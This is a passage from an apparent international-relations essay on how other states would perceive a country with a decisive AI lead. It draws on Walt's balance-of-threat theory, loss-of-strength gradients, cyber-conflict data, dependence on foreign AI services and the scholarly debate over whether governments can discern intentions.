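A government can act without believing that its rival will get a decisive advantage. If it wrongly dismisses the possibility, it could lose its independence, while extra warheads and launchers cost only money, so a cautious planner will buy them against even a small chance. As Mueller argues, what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what AI can do.

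Missile defence has already produced such a reaction. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and built a system that could stop a few missiles at most. Russia had thousands of warheads and was in no danger of losing its deterrent, but it still developed new weapons to get around the system, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon thinks American missile defence contributed to that decision.

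Britain has far fewer warheads than Russia, so an American missile shield could more easily make its arsenal useless. Yet Britain was not alarmed, and it let the United States use a radar station in Yorkshire as part of the system. The shield could in theory weaken both countries' arsenals, but it frightened only Russia, which already distrusted the United States. This fits Walt's theory well and suggests that talk of a decisive AI advantage will alienate the leader's rivals much sooner than its friends.

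An AI lead could still be dangerous. Pimpale expects worried nuclear powers to build more weapons, shorten the time they allow for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. Winter-Levy adds that some protective steps, such as letting junior officers order a launch in case headquarters is cut off, raise the risk of accidents. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces, but he doubts that Washington could control the message because AI companies attract investment by promising dramatic results.

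A rival's beliefs can also make a lead less threatening. If Chinese officials are confident that their missiles would survive, as Fearon thinks they should be, they have less reason to fear an American lead or to attack it. A leader therefore gains when its rival has a secure arsenal, though its generals may find this hard to accept.

### Can outsiders tell defence from attack?

In 1978 the American scholar Robert Jervis argued that a state can arm without frightening its neighbours if they can tell its defensive weapons from its offensive ones. A fortress, for example, is clearly defensive because it cannot be used to invade. A few applications of AI are also clearly defensive, but many more can be used for both attack and defence.

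| What AI improves | Does it help an attacker? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws in one's own software | Little, unless the attacker fears retaliation in kind | Partly, since many fixes are public |
| Tracing where a cyberattack came from | No | Rarely |
| Finding flaws in software that others use | Yes | Not until someone exploits them |
| Drones and mines | Yes, though perhaps less than it helps defenders | Numbers yes, software no |
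| Missile defence | Yes, if it blocks the reply to a first strike | Yes, over years |
| Watching oceans and roads from space | Yes, by locating missiles | Satellites yes, analysis no |

Missile defence, despite its name, can help a state attack by protecting it from retaliation, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems in 1972. Thoroughly secured networks could have a similar but weaker effect, since a leading state that nobody can hack has less to lose by hacking others.

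In the same RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI is used throughout the civilian and military sectors, and its uses in each look alike, so inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing commercial and military secrets that no government wants to reveal. The same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions or to search satellite images for missile launchers, and it looks the same from outside in either case.

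Rivals would notice thousands of new interceptors or a net of sensors across an ocean, and would have years to respond. Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice if the United States simply became much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects. A leader that had never used its models this way would also find it hard to reassure rivals, because they could see nothing about its data centres that would prove it.

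## Does distance still protect states from an AI leader?

A government that cannot tell what a rival's data centres are for still knows how far away the rival is. In Walt's theory, nearby states are more threatening because military force is hard to move over long distances. An army fighting 5,000 kilometres from home needs ships to bring its fuel, food and ammunition, and warships to guard those ships, while the defenders fight next to their own depots. Distance also gives defenders more time. In June 1950 North Korean troops took Seoul, about 50 kilometres from the border, in three days, whereas a fleet needs weeks to cross the Pacific.

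States also care less and know less about distant places. An article in 19FortyFive, an online defence magazine, calls these effects the "loss-of-interest gradient" and the "loss-of-information gradient", and notes that armies fight harder at home than abroad. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, cites Afghanistan, which outlasted Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States because its people cared more about the outcome. AI could give an invader better information without giving its voters any new reason to care about the war.

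### How fast power fades

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding diagrammed how a country's strength declines with distance and called this the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes his model as a world of only two countries, one at each end of a line. Each is strongest at home and loses strength steadily as its forces move away, and at some point between them the two are equally strong.

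Suppose country A has 100 units of military strength at home, country B has 60, and they are 8,000 kilometres apart. Each loses 10 units for every 1,000 kilometres from home. They are equal at a point 6,000 kilometres from A, where each can use 40 units. B is stronger within 2,000 kilometres of its own capital, although it is much weaker overall. A can improve its position by increasing its total strength or by losing less of it over distance, for instance by building bases abroad.

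| | A at the start | A with 20 more units | A losing strength half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's strength 1,000 km from home | 90 | 110 | 95 |
| A's strength 4,000 km from home | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| A's strength at B's capital | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Point where A and B are equal | 6,000 km from A | 7,000 km from A | B's capital |

If the rate of loss stayed the same, A would need 140 units at home to match B at B's capital. Boulding reasoned similarly about the Cold War. He thought it more reasonable for the United States to station forces in Europe than to add to its total power, though Demarest and colleagues note that he hedged this with "disclaimers and exceptions".

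An AI lead could change either number. If it mainly makes the leader richer, the strength facing every other country rises by the same amount. If it mainly makes force cheaper to move, with cargo ships that need no crew and drones that need no food or rescue, the strength facing distant countries rises most. A neighbour 1,000 kilometres away goes from facing 90 units to facing 95, while a country 8,000 kilometres away goes from 20 to 60. The United States would lose more goodwill from such a lead than China would, because many countries have tolerated American power partly for its remoteness, while China's neighbours already face Chinese power at nearly full strength.

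Boulding thought that aircraft and missiles had flattened the gradient a good deal. But defenders also have missiles, and a transport ship is a large, slow target that AI would help them find. Nobody knows yet which effect is larger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that neglect of the gradient has caused some of the confusion over whether equal or unequal power leads to war.

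### The stopping power of water

John Mearsheimer, an American realist, thinks the sea matters much more than distance. In his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, he argues that armies are the core of military power even in a nuclear world. Navies and air forces cannot conquer territory by themselves, and they are poor at forcing other states to give it up. An attacker coming by sea therefore has to land an army, and landing on a defended coast is one of the hardest things an army can do. Mearsheimer calls this the stopping power of water.

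By the summer of 1940 Germany had beaten every army it had met in Western Europe, but it never crossed the Strait of Dover, which is about 33 kilometres wide. The Allies did cross the Channel in 1944, after years of preparation, with control of the sea and air and a friendly country to start from. Water also makes the state behind it look less dangerous, as David Blagden suggested of sea powers. McCallion thinks this is why Britain and later the United States could act as balancers, intervening only when one power threatened to dominate a continent.

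Better targeting could help either side during a sea crossing, but no AI system removes the need to land soldiers if the attacker wants to hold territory.

### What crosses borders for free

Cyberattacks don't weaken with distance. Once a country has a model that can break into networks, attacking a target 10,000 kilometres away takes about the same resources as attacking one next door. In 2022, Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania, more than 2,500 kilometres away, because Albania had let an exiled Iranian opposition group hold a conference there. Iran had no realistic way to send troops. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause.

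Influence campaigns have also become cheap. In 2016 a company in St Petersburg had dozens of employees posing as Americans online, often in awkward English. A frontier model writes fluently in any widely spoken language, so a campaign run from St Petersburg need not cost more if it targets Chile instead of Finland, although it is doubtful whether such campaigns change many votes. Ordinary AI services are just as easy to supply at a distance. Gomez and Shandler add in *Trust at Risk* that a bomb hurts the people near it most, while a cyberattack has no physical centre from which the harm spreads.

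Two studies of cyber conflict between 2000 and 2014 found a geographical pattern, which one would not expect if distance no longer mattered online. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, documented 110 incidents and 45 disputes between rival states. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of active rivals had fought in cyberspace, and most of the disputes were between countries in the same region. Baronchelli (2018), in *Conflict in Cyber-Space*, analysed incidents from 2000 to 2014 as a network and also found that geography helped to determine who attacked whom.

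This supports Walt less than it seems to. Countries often become rivals by quarrelling over borders, so a list of rivals is largely a list of neighbours. An article in Small Wars Journal cites research in which countries with a disputed border, or a neighbour at war, were nearly five times as likely to enter a war themselves, and it predicts that cyber conflict will follow the same pattern even though networks cross borders. So neighbours may hack each other because they have more to fight about. Walt's proximity factor is about how easily a state can reach a target, and on that the data point the other way. The most attacked country in Baronchelli's network was the United States, which has an ocean between it and nearly all its serious rivals.

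Victims' reactions are better evidence for Walt. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, rivals in the same region responded badly to cyber operations, while attacks from outside the region had little effect on relations. This makes sense if governments treat a neighbour's intrusion as a possible first step towards an invasion. Russia attacked Ukrainian networks before it invaded in February 2022. One of those attacks, on a satellite internet service, also cut off remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. That was a nuisance for Germany, which did not face an invasion.

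### What still takes ships and soldiers

Cyberattacks have also rarely made other states give in. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes an expanded version of Valeriano and Maness's data, which covers 433 incidents between 2000 and 2020. Spying made up 61% and simple disruption 28%. Only 2.8%, or about a dozen, led the victim to concede anything. No incident rated above six on a ten-point severity scale.

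One reason is that a specific threat tells the victim what to repair. If a hacker warns a power company about a hole in its network, the company can fix it before the hacker uses it. An AI leader might escape this problem if it could find new flaws faster than anyone else could fix them, since it could then threaten a blackout without revealing how it would cause one. All of the data predate models that can break into a network unaided, and they come from public reports, which miss whatever stayed secret. They describe the past well but are unreliable for predicting what a state with a long lead in AI could do.

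The war in Ukraine allows a direct comparison between hacking and bombing. Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours. Russian missiles and drones have since left millions of people without electricity, sometimes for days, by wrecking equipment that takes months to replace. *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* (Clipea, 2026) cites an estimate that 75–85% of cyberattacks on Ukraine only flooded systems with traffic, and that 2–3% were highly destructive data-wiping operations. Where hacking did little damage to Ukraine's digital infrastructure, Russia struck data centres and telecoms from the air. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) found no discernible link between cyberattacks and fighting on the ground, but warned that this could change as armies learned to combine the two. It also noted that many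 countries still struggle to coordinate aircraft with ground troops a century after the First World War.

A blockade also requires physical forces near the target. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and China could try to stop the tankers with ships from its own ports. A hostile United States would have to send ships across the Pacific or use bases that a nearby country had agreed to host. Ruling a conquered population takes even more people, to guard bridges and arrest opponents. Until machines can do that work in large numbers and be shipped there, distance protects a country from the worst an AI leader could do to it.

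### Dependence on the leader's systems

A country's digital connections can expose it to distant threats. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, argue that as a country's internet access grows, it becomes more likely to start or suffer cyber conflict and less likely to start or suffer conventional conflict. Relying on another country's AI exposes a country much more than internet access does. Suppose a country's hospitals use a foreign model to read scans and schedule operations, and its tax ministry uses the same model to process returns. The leading state could order the company that supplies the model to stop the service or hand over the records. It could also have the company alter the model's behaviour, which would be harder to notice. It could do all this without breaking into the country's systems, because the model is already in use there.

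Older networks gave their owners similar powers. Within hours of entering the First World War, Britain cut Germany's transatlantic telegraph cables. Germany had to send messages over lines that passed through Britain, and in 1917 British codebreakers read one in which the German foreign minister offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The United States used this kind of power against Britain in 1956, when Britain invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal. It refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to leave, and Britain did. The United States sent no troops, and the two countries were close allies.

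Dependence differs from distance in two ways that matter for the theory. States can change it, since a ministry can pay to switch suppliers but Poland cannot move away from Russia. It is also usually unequal, whereas distance is the same in both directions. The economist Albert Hirschman described in 1945 how Nazi Germany had exploited unequal dependence in south-eastern Europe. By 1939 Germany bought well over half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for a tiny part of Germany's trade, so a quarrel would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

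How a country gets its AI also affects how exposed it is. Most leading American companies run their best models on their own servers and can cut off a customer. Leading Chinese developers often publish models that anyone can download, and Beijing can't recall a copy already running in Jakarta. If these practices continue, a Chinese lead would give China less power to cut others off than an American lead gives the United States. Users of downloaded models still have to worry about hidden flaws and need advanced chips, most of which are American designs. Washington already restricts Chinese companies' use of such chips in other countries' data centres.

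It would be a mistake to stretch Walt's concept of proximity to cover dependence on a leader's AI systems. Walt meant geographic nearness, which anyone can check on a map. If an analyst may call a supplier in California "near" to a hospital in Oslo, the analyst may call any frightening state near, and critics already complain that the theory is too elastic. Dependence fits better under offensive capability, because it lets a leader easily threaten another country's vital systems. People usually speak of offensive capability as something a state simply has, like a number of bombers, but dependence varies from one customer to the next, so the leader's offensive capability has to be estimated separately for each country. A researcher could ask how much of a government's work would stop within a week if the leader withdrew its systems, and how long it would take to replace them.

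Dependence also gives a government more to fear but makes resistance harder, as a powerful neighbour did for King Leopold's Belgium. One would therefore expect a government to look for other suppliers early, while it can still withstand a dispute with the leader. If it waits until its hospitals cannot work without the leader's models, it may do nothing even if it is alarmed.

### Tokyo, Warsaw and Ottawa

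If the United States or China gained the same AI lead, with the same models and number of chips, geography alone would make different governments see it very differently.

Tokyo is about 2,100 kilometres from Beijing and 10,900 from Washington. China claims the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, and its missiles can already reach Japan from the Chinese mainland. A Chinese lead in AI would add to military power that weakens little over so short a distance. American power is close too, since the United States keeps about 55,000 troops in Japan, but they are there under a treaty that either country can end with a year's notice. Japan hosts these troops to offset China's power, but an ally next to the other side's territory is likely to become part of the battlefield in a war. *Alliance Formation in Regional Space* (2025) models rival great powers extending their alliances, and in the model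 geography affects which countries would suffer the collateral damage of a war between them.

Warsaw is about 6,900 kilometres from Beijing and 7,200 from Washington, so distance gives Poland almost no reason to prefer one leader to the other. But Poland borders Russia, and much of it is open, flat land, which the American think tank Defense Priorities describes as best suited to tanks. McCallion notes that NATO's eastern members tend to fear Russia more than its western members do. Poland would therefore care most about what each leader did for Moscow. A Chinese lead would become a near threat if China shared its AI with the Russian army. Poland would welcome an American lead if it expected the Americans to use their AI in Poland's defence, but would otherwise take little comfort in it.

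Canada's position is the reverse of Japan's. Ottawa is less than 100 kilometres from the American border and more than 10,000 from Beijing, and about two-thirds of Canadians live within 100 kilometres of the United States. Canada also sells about three-quarters of its goods exports there, so it depends heavily on its nearest neighbour. Judged by distance and trade alone, an American lead should worry Canada more than it worries almost any other country, and a Chinese lead should worry Canada far less. Canada can reduce its dependence by buying or building other AI systems, but China is too far away to be much use as a protector. Unless European states were willing to help, Canada could not use a distant ally to offset its neighbour, as Japan can. Canada's view of American intentions therefore matters more than Japan's.

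### A land power or a sea power?

Levy and Thompson found that over five centuries the great powers often allied against the strongest army in Europe but rarely against the strongest navy. An AI leader is like a sea power in that it can't occupy a country's capital with models and chips alone, though it can use them to spy on the country, disrupt it and profit from it. It also earns money, as the old sea powers did, by selling to the countries it might threaten, and it loses customers if it frightens them.

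The comparison with sea power fails inside the customer's borders. Norman Angell could argue in 1915 that British sea power did not interfere in other people's political life, roughly because a navy's guns reached only a few miles inland. A government could not say the same of a foreign AI system that drafts its regulations, advises its police and answers its citizens' questions about an election.

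Britain was a sea power on the other side of the world, but it was able to attack far inland in China during the First Opium War. In 1842, British steamships towed a fleet up the Yangtze. British troops took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the canal that carried grain north to Beijing, and then threatened Nanjing. The Chinese government signed a treaty that gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade. Britain wanted markets more than land and never tried to conquer China. Levy and Thompson studied great powers, so their findings offer less reassurance to much weaker countries.

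Whether distance protects other states also depends on which state leads. China borders fourteen countries, has about two million people in its armed forces, and has unresolved territorial disputes with India, Japan, Vietnam and the Philippines. Its neighbours already judge it as a land power, and AI would make it a stronger one. Japan and Poland can see the United States as a sea power, at least while it doesn't use its lead to make distant wars easier to fight. It has never looked that way to Mexico, which lost about half its territory after an American army occupied its capital in 1847.

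## Can states know what a great power intends?

How dangerous an American lead in AI looks to Canadian officials depends largely on what they think the United States means to do with it. Walt made such beliefs one of his four factors in how threatening a state appears, but he said little about how governments form them or how often they get them right. Some realists think no great power can be confident that another means well. If so, an AI leader's good intentions would do little to reassure other states, because they could never be sure it had them.

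### Plans, motives and means

*Identifying intentions* (Rostoks, 2017) quotes the political scientist Sebastian Rosato, who defines a state's intentions as the actions it plans to take under certain circumstances. Intentions differ from motives, which are the goals behind the plan, and from capabilities, which are the means of carrying it out. When Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981, its motive was fear of an Iraqi bomb and its capability was aircraft that could reach Baghdad. Other governments knew about both, but the raid still surprised them.

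A state's intentions can depend on its circumstances, which AI may change. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) distinguishes expansionist states, which are determined to extend their power, from opportunistic ones, which would like more power but won't sacrifice much to get it. An opportunistic government may leave its neighbour alone for decades because too many people would die in an attack. If AI made it possible to attack with few deaths, the government might do so even though its aims hadn't changed.

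A spy could in principle steal a state's present plans, but not the plans it has yet to make. In 1925 Germany signed the Locarno treaty, which kept its troops out of the Rhineland, on the French border. Even if the French had been able to read the mind of Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister who negotiated the treaty, and had found no plan to send troops in, they could not have learned from him that Hitler would send them in eleven years later.

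### Rosato's case for pessimism

Rosato made his argument in a 2014 article and a 2021 book. A 2015 summary, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, begins with the point that even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival. They want to keep those plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if asked.

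Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and Rosato thinks all of it is poor. It is hard to tell whether a state wants security or domination. Historians who have the archives still disagree about which of these Imperial Germany wanted, and a state that only wants security may decide to get it by destroying a rival. Rosato also distrusts shared ideology as evidence. He writes that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War, though many historians would hesitate to call the Kaiser's Germany liberal. He doesn't trust democracy as evidence either, arguing that elected leaders can use their privileged information to persuade a peaceful public to go to war.

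In his view, a great power's conduct is no better a guide to its intentions. Great powers rarely disarm much, because disarming is dangerous. They also need a mixture of weapons, and governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A strong state can join an institution that forbids aggression and then ignore its rules. A peaceful record helps only if the same leader still has the same goals and faces the same situation at home and abroad.

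States also have reasons to mislead each other. An aggressor wants to look harmless until it is ready, and a peaceful state may want to look fierce to deter attack. Rosato cites the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping, who advised his country to conceal its capacities and plans until it was ready to act.

A state's future intentions are even harder to know than its current ones. New leaders come to power, old ones reconsider, and a shift in power or a new technology can lead a government to revise its plans. Rosato concludes that if China completes its rise, it and the United States will enter an intense contest that neither can avoid through talks.

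Rosato's points about secrecy and the future are hard to dispute. His treatment of indirect evidence is weak. He shows that each kind can mislead, but evidence that can mislead can still deserve attention, as a smoke alarm does.

### How much confidence is enough?

Four scholars, including Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, disputed Rosato's claims in an exchange of letters, *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). According to Rostoks, they objected mainly to how much certainty he required. Glaser and Kydd point out that a rational state can cooperate without being nearly certain of the other side's good faith, as long as it puts the probability above some threshold.

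*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes Kydd's own model of mistrust, which shows where such a threshold comes from. A peaceful state must choose whether to cooperate or compete with another state. The other state will cooperate if it, too, is peaceful, but not if it is hostile. In one version of the payoffs, the peaceful state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it competes against a cooperative partner, 0 if both compete, and −1 if it cooperates and is exploited.

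If the other state is peaceful with probability *t*, cooperating is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average and competing is worth *t*. Cooperating is better whenever *t* is above one half, so a government needs only slightly favourable odds to justify it.

The answer changes if being exploited costs more. If the loss is *L* instead of 1, the threshold becomes *L*/(1 + *L*):

| Loss if the other side exploits you | Confidence needed before cooperating |
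|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

On these illustrative numbers, both sides can be right. Glaser and Kydd are right about a trade dispute or a small frontier quarrel, where a mistake is survivable, and Rosato is close to right where a mistake would be fatal. An AI lead that mostly made its holder richer would leave other governments near the top of the table. One that looked likely to become a decisive strategic advantage would push them towards the bottom, where they would demand more certainty than anyone can provide. The table also assumes that competing protects the state that chooses it, but a country that would lose either way gains nothing from that precaution.

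Real people seem to be warier than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for a dollar or two a round. When players knew their partner had only a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, pairs who were both peaceful usually ended in conflict, and did so 60–80% of the time even under conditions that, according to the model, should have helped them trust each other. These results may not carry over to foreign ministers, who have advisers, months to think and much more to lose.

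Mark Haas and John Owen, the other two critics, made a simpler point, which is that states often make major errors in judging capabilities as well. Realists like Rosato tell governments to watch capabilities because intentions are too uncertain. But if uncertainty were a good enough reason to ignore a kind of evidence, governments would have to stop counting missiles too. (Haas also thinks that governments judge each other by how far apart their ideologies are, which is a separate question.)

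Rosato's fullest answer is *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book that disputes six arguments that states can know each other's intentions. One is that several weak clues can together be reliable. Suppose a government sees five signs of good faith, each twice as likely to come from a peaceful state as from a hostile one. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds that the other state is peaceful by 32, raising an even chance to 97%.

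Rosato rejects the argument. Its doubtful assumption is that the signs are independent. A hostile state that wants to look peaceful will fake all five for the same reason, so together they may be little better evidence than one. The useful signs are those a government couldn't fake or wouldn't think to fake.

In *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato tests his theory on five relationships that other scholars regard as examples of trust, including Germany and Russia in the Bismarck era and the Soviet Union and the United States from 1985 to 1990. Choosing these cases is good practice because they look the worst for his theory. He finds that in all five, the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and kept competing.

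Whether Britain knew what the United States intended depends on how much certainty knowing requires. Between 1895 and 1906 Britain stopped competing with the United States in the western hemisphere. Irfan (2023) summarises the book's explanation in the review *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*: Britain had too many rivals to compete with all of them, and America was far away, so Britain retreated for lack of money, not because it trusted the United States. That is probably true but incomplete. By 1906 Britain had also withdrawn its last garrisons from Canada, which shared a very long border with the United States. The British could not rule out an American attack, but they were confident enough about American intentions to leave Canada without British troops.

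### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence governments actually use to judge intentions. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her cases are American judgments of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term, and British judgments of Nazi Germany between 1934 and 1939.

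Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders paid most attention to a few of the adversary's actions and to their own impressions of the people they met. They seldom agreed on which actions mattered. When Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Ethiopia in 1978, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the intervention as part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was taking an opportunity. Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but left out the Soviet military build-up.

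Jimmy Carter made up his mind about Soviet intentions only when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and believed they understood each other. After the invasion, Brezhnev told him that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter took as an insult to his intelligence. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, still thought the invasion was mainly defensive.

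Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, but after four summit meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev he thought of him as something close to a friend. He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them received exit permits. The withdrawal from Afghanistan, which began in the spring of 1988, and Gorbachev's plans for contested elections also helped convince him that the Soviet Union had changed. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, watched the same events and concluded that nothing important had changed.

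The intelligence services relied on different evidence. American agencies under Carter disagreed about what Moscow wanted, but all of them argued from the size and quality of its arsenal. Those that thought the Soviet Union stronger also expected it to be more aggressive. Under Reagan they treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics. In November 1989, five days after the Berlin Wall opened, an official estimate still warned of a possible unprovoked Soviet attack on Western Europe. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to habit and expertise, since agencies spend most of their effort counting weapons and so use the count to answer other questions too.

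She doesn't try to say who judged correctly, but hindsight allows a rough assessment. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938 and thought him "a man who could be relied upon". Reagan relied on the same kind of impression and did much better. In April 1938, Britain's Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, more than two years after it actually went to war. The best British forecaster was Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office. By 1934 he had concluded, partly from what Hitler and other Germans wrote and said in public, that Hitler meant to overturn the order in eastern Europe soon.

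None of the methods worked well in these cases, which supports Rosato. But the leaders did not treat the question as unanswerable and assume the worst, which counts against him. They formed opinions about the other side's intentions and changed policy when those opinions changed. Walt was right to include perceived intentions, though the three cases also show that people within one government may perceive them differently. Irfan raises the same difficulty about Rosato's book, asking whether what a few leaders think can be treated as what the state thinks.

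If intelligence analysts infer hostility from weapons, a researcher who tests Walt's theory using "perceived intentions" from their reports counts offensive capability twice. Yarhi-Milo found that the reasoning could even be circular. Analysts assumed hostile intentions when they estimated how many missiles Moscow would build, and then used the number of missiles as evidence of its intentions. Foreign intelligence services will probably think worse of an AI leader's intentions as its models improve, even if it does nothing else.

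All of Yarhi-Milo's observers belonged to great powers. Most states facing an AI leader will be more like Latvia, which can never match its neighbour Russia. Rostoks interviewed ten senior Latvian decision-makers, who called military capabilities crucial but also gave weight to Russia's illiberal politics, its grip on public opinion at home and its recent breaches of international agreements. Ten interviews are thin evidence, and officials may describe their reasoning as more orderly than it was. Still, Latvia kept its defence spending low for years after it joined NATO in 2004, while Russia was modernising its forces, so Latvian officials presumably thought they knew something about Russian or American plans that they couldn't have learned from military capabilities alone.

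### Judging a company and a government together

To predict how a leading state will use frontier AI, a foreign ministry has to work out what that state's government and several companies intend, and then guess which of them will get its way. Predicting what the Soviet Union would do with its missiles required understanding only one government.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Chinese military researchers studied the match for what it implied about machines that could help to command armies. Because Google owned DeepMind, they took its success as a sign of American power. Yet DeepMind's founders had reportedly made Google agree, when it bought the company in 2014, to keep their technology out of military use. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that promise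 in February 2025, and in December the Pentagon gave its staff access to Google's Gemini models. In 2016, the company's nationality was a better guide to what would happen than its intentions were.

The United States views Chinese companies in the same way, and has a stronger legal basis for doing so, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Even if a Chinese developer wants only to win customers, a foreign government would be unwise to rely on that.

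The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows how hard it is to judge American intentions. An official in Brasília could take it as good news, because an American company publicly tried to refuse its own government something, or as bad news, because the government punished the company. Which interpretation is right depends on who would win a more serious dispute, and probably nobody in Washington knows that either.

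Companies leak more than ministries, which slightly weakens Rosato's point about private plans. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Outsiders learned a lot about the project that the Pentagon would not have volunteered. The episode revealed Google's intentions, and the company let the contract lapse, but the state's intentions did not change and the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers.

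### Governments change faster than capabilities

President Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. An outsider who had understood Biden's intentions perfectly would have had to assess US intentions again, even though the country still had the same chips and models.

China has no scheduled change of government, and its constitution has not limited the president's terms since 2018. This makes its intentions easier to predict for the next few years but harder to predict after that, because so much depends on Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies and has no named successor.

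Even a small yearly chance that a trusted leader will turn hostile adds up over time. Suppose other states knew the leader was harmless today, but thought there was a 3% chance each year that it would become permanently hostile. The chance that it was still harmless would be 89% after four years and 54% after twenty. A state that needed 91% confidence, as in the middle row of the earlier table, would have it for three years.

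Other states therefore need to look further ahead the longer the lead lasts. If followers can catch up, or at least repair their defences, within a year or two, they mostly need to know the present government's intentions. If the lead compounds until nobody can challenge it, they also have to guess the intentions of every later government.

Secrecy also makes intentions harder to judge, because past conduct is evidence only if other states could have seen it. If a country has not invaded anyone for thirty years, that is some evidence of its intentions, since nobody can hide an invasion. But a country that has apparently never used its AI models to read its allies' mail may have done so without being detected.

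### Would openness or better spying help?

Openness about models mostly reveals capabilities. If a company publishes test results or lets foreign testers examine a system, other governments can stop guessing how good it is at breaking into networks. That would reassure leaders who had been imagining something worse. It might not reassure their intelligence services, which on Yarhi-Milo's evidence would treat a high score as a sign of hostility.

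Other states also learn little from published models about how a government uses AI, since it may be running a private version without the public version's safeguards. A state that leads in AI could make promises about how it uses its models and try to make them believable, but that is a matter of commitment more than openness.

AI-aided espionage looks more promising at first, since models could read material that agencies don't have the staff to read. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said that intelligence was always better at counting heads than at divining what went on inside them. Models would certainly improve the counting. They might also avoid the habit Yarhi-Milo describes, of returning to the missile count, by weighing speeches, troop movements, budgets and personal meetings together.

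Three obstacles would remain. First, no amount of reading will uncover a plan that nobody has made yet. Second, the other side can use the same models to produce false documents, and it will put less in writing once it knows that somebody is reading everything. Third, leaders may ignore the result, and those who have met a foreign leader may well trust their own impressions over a machine's estimate. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that whenever he briefed the president, he had to remember that Carter had just met Brezhnev and he himself never had.

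The gains would also be unequal. If officials in other countries draft their plans with the leader's systems, the leader could read those plans as they are written, which is close to the direct knowledge of intentions that Rosato thinks great powers almost never get. The leader would then have less reason to fear its customers, but they would know no more about it than before, because its own plans would stay in its own data centres.

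## Could an AI leader prove that it means no harm?

A leading state can keep its plans hidden in its own data centres, but other governments can still watch what it does, and they can learn more from some acts than from others. A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing the same. For example, a country that never meant to invade anyone can scrap its landing ships with little loss, but a country planning an invasion would be giving up ships it needs.

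Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could send such signals if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, or seemed about to. Under their proposal, which they call restraint, the United States would decide not to threaten any other state's survival, even if its AI made that easy, and would try to convince other governments of this. The proposal is meant to protect the United States, since a frightened nuclear power such as China or Russia might start a preventive war that would hurt the United States badly even if it won. Patell and Guest leave other countries for later research, but most of their argument would also apply to a Chinese lead.

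### Why promises wear out

In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea. By then it had recovered from the collapse of the 1990s and rebuilt its army, and Vladimir Putin had replaced Boris Yeltsin, who had made the promise.

Patell and Guest name both changes. The power shift problem is that a promise or penalty that binds a state today may have little effect once the state is far stronger. A fine of $100 billion would hurt any government now, but much less if AI had made its economy ten times larger. The type shift problem is that a state's aims can change, because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can get more. No official has ever held a decisive advantage over every other country, so even a spotless record is weak evidence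 of how he or she would use one.

### Four kinds of cost

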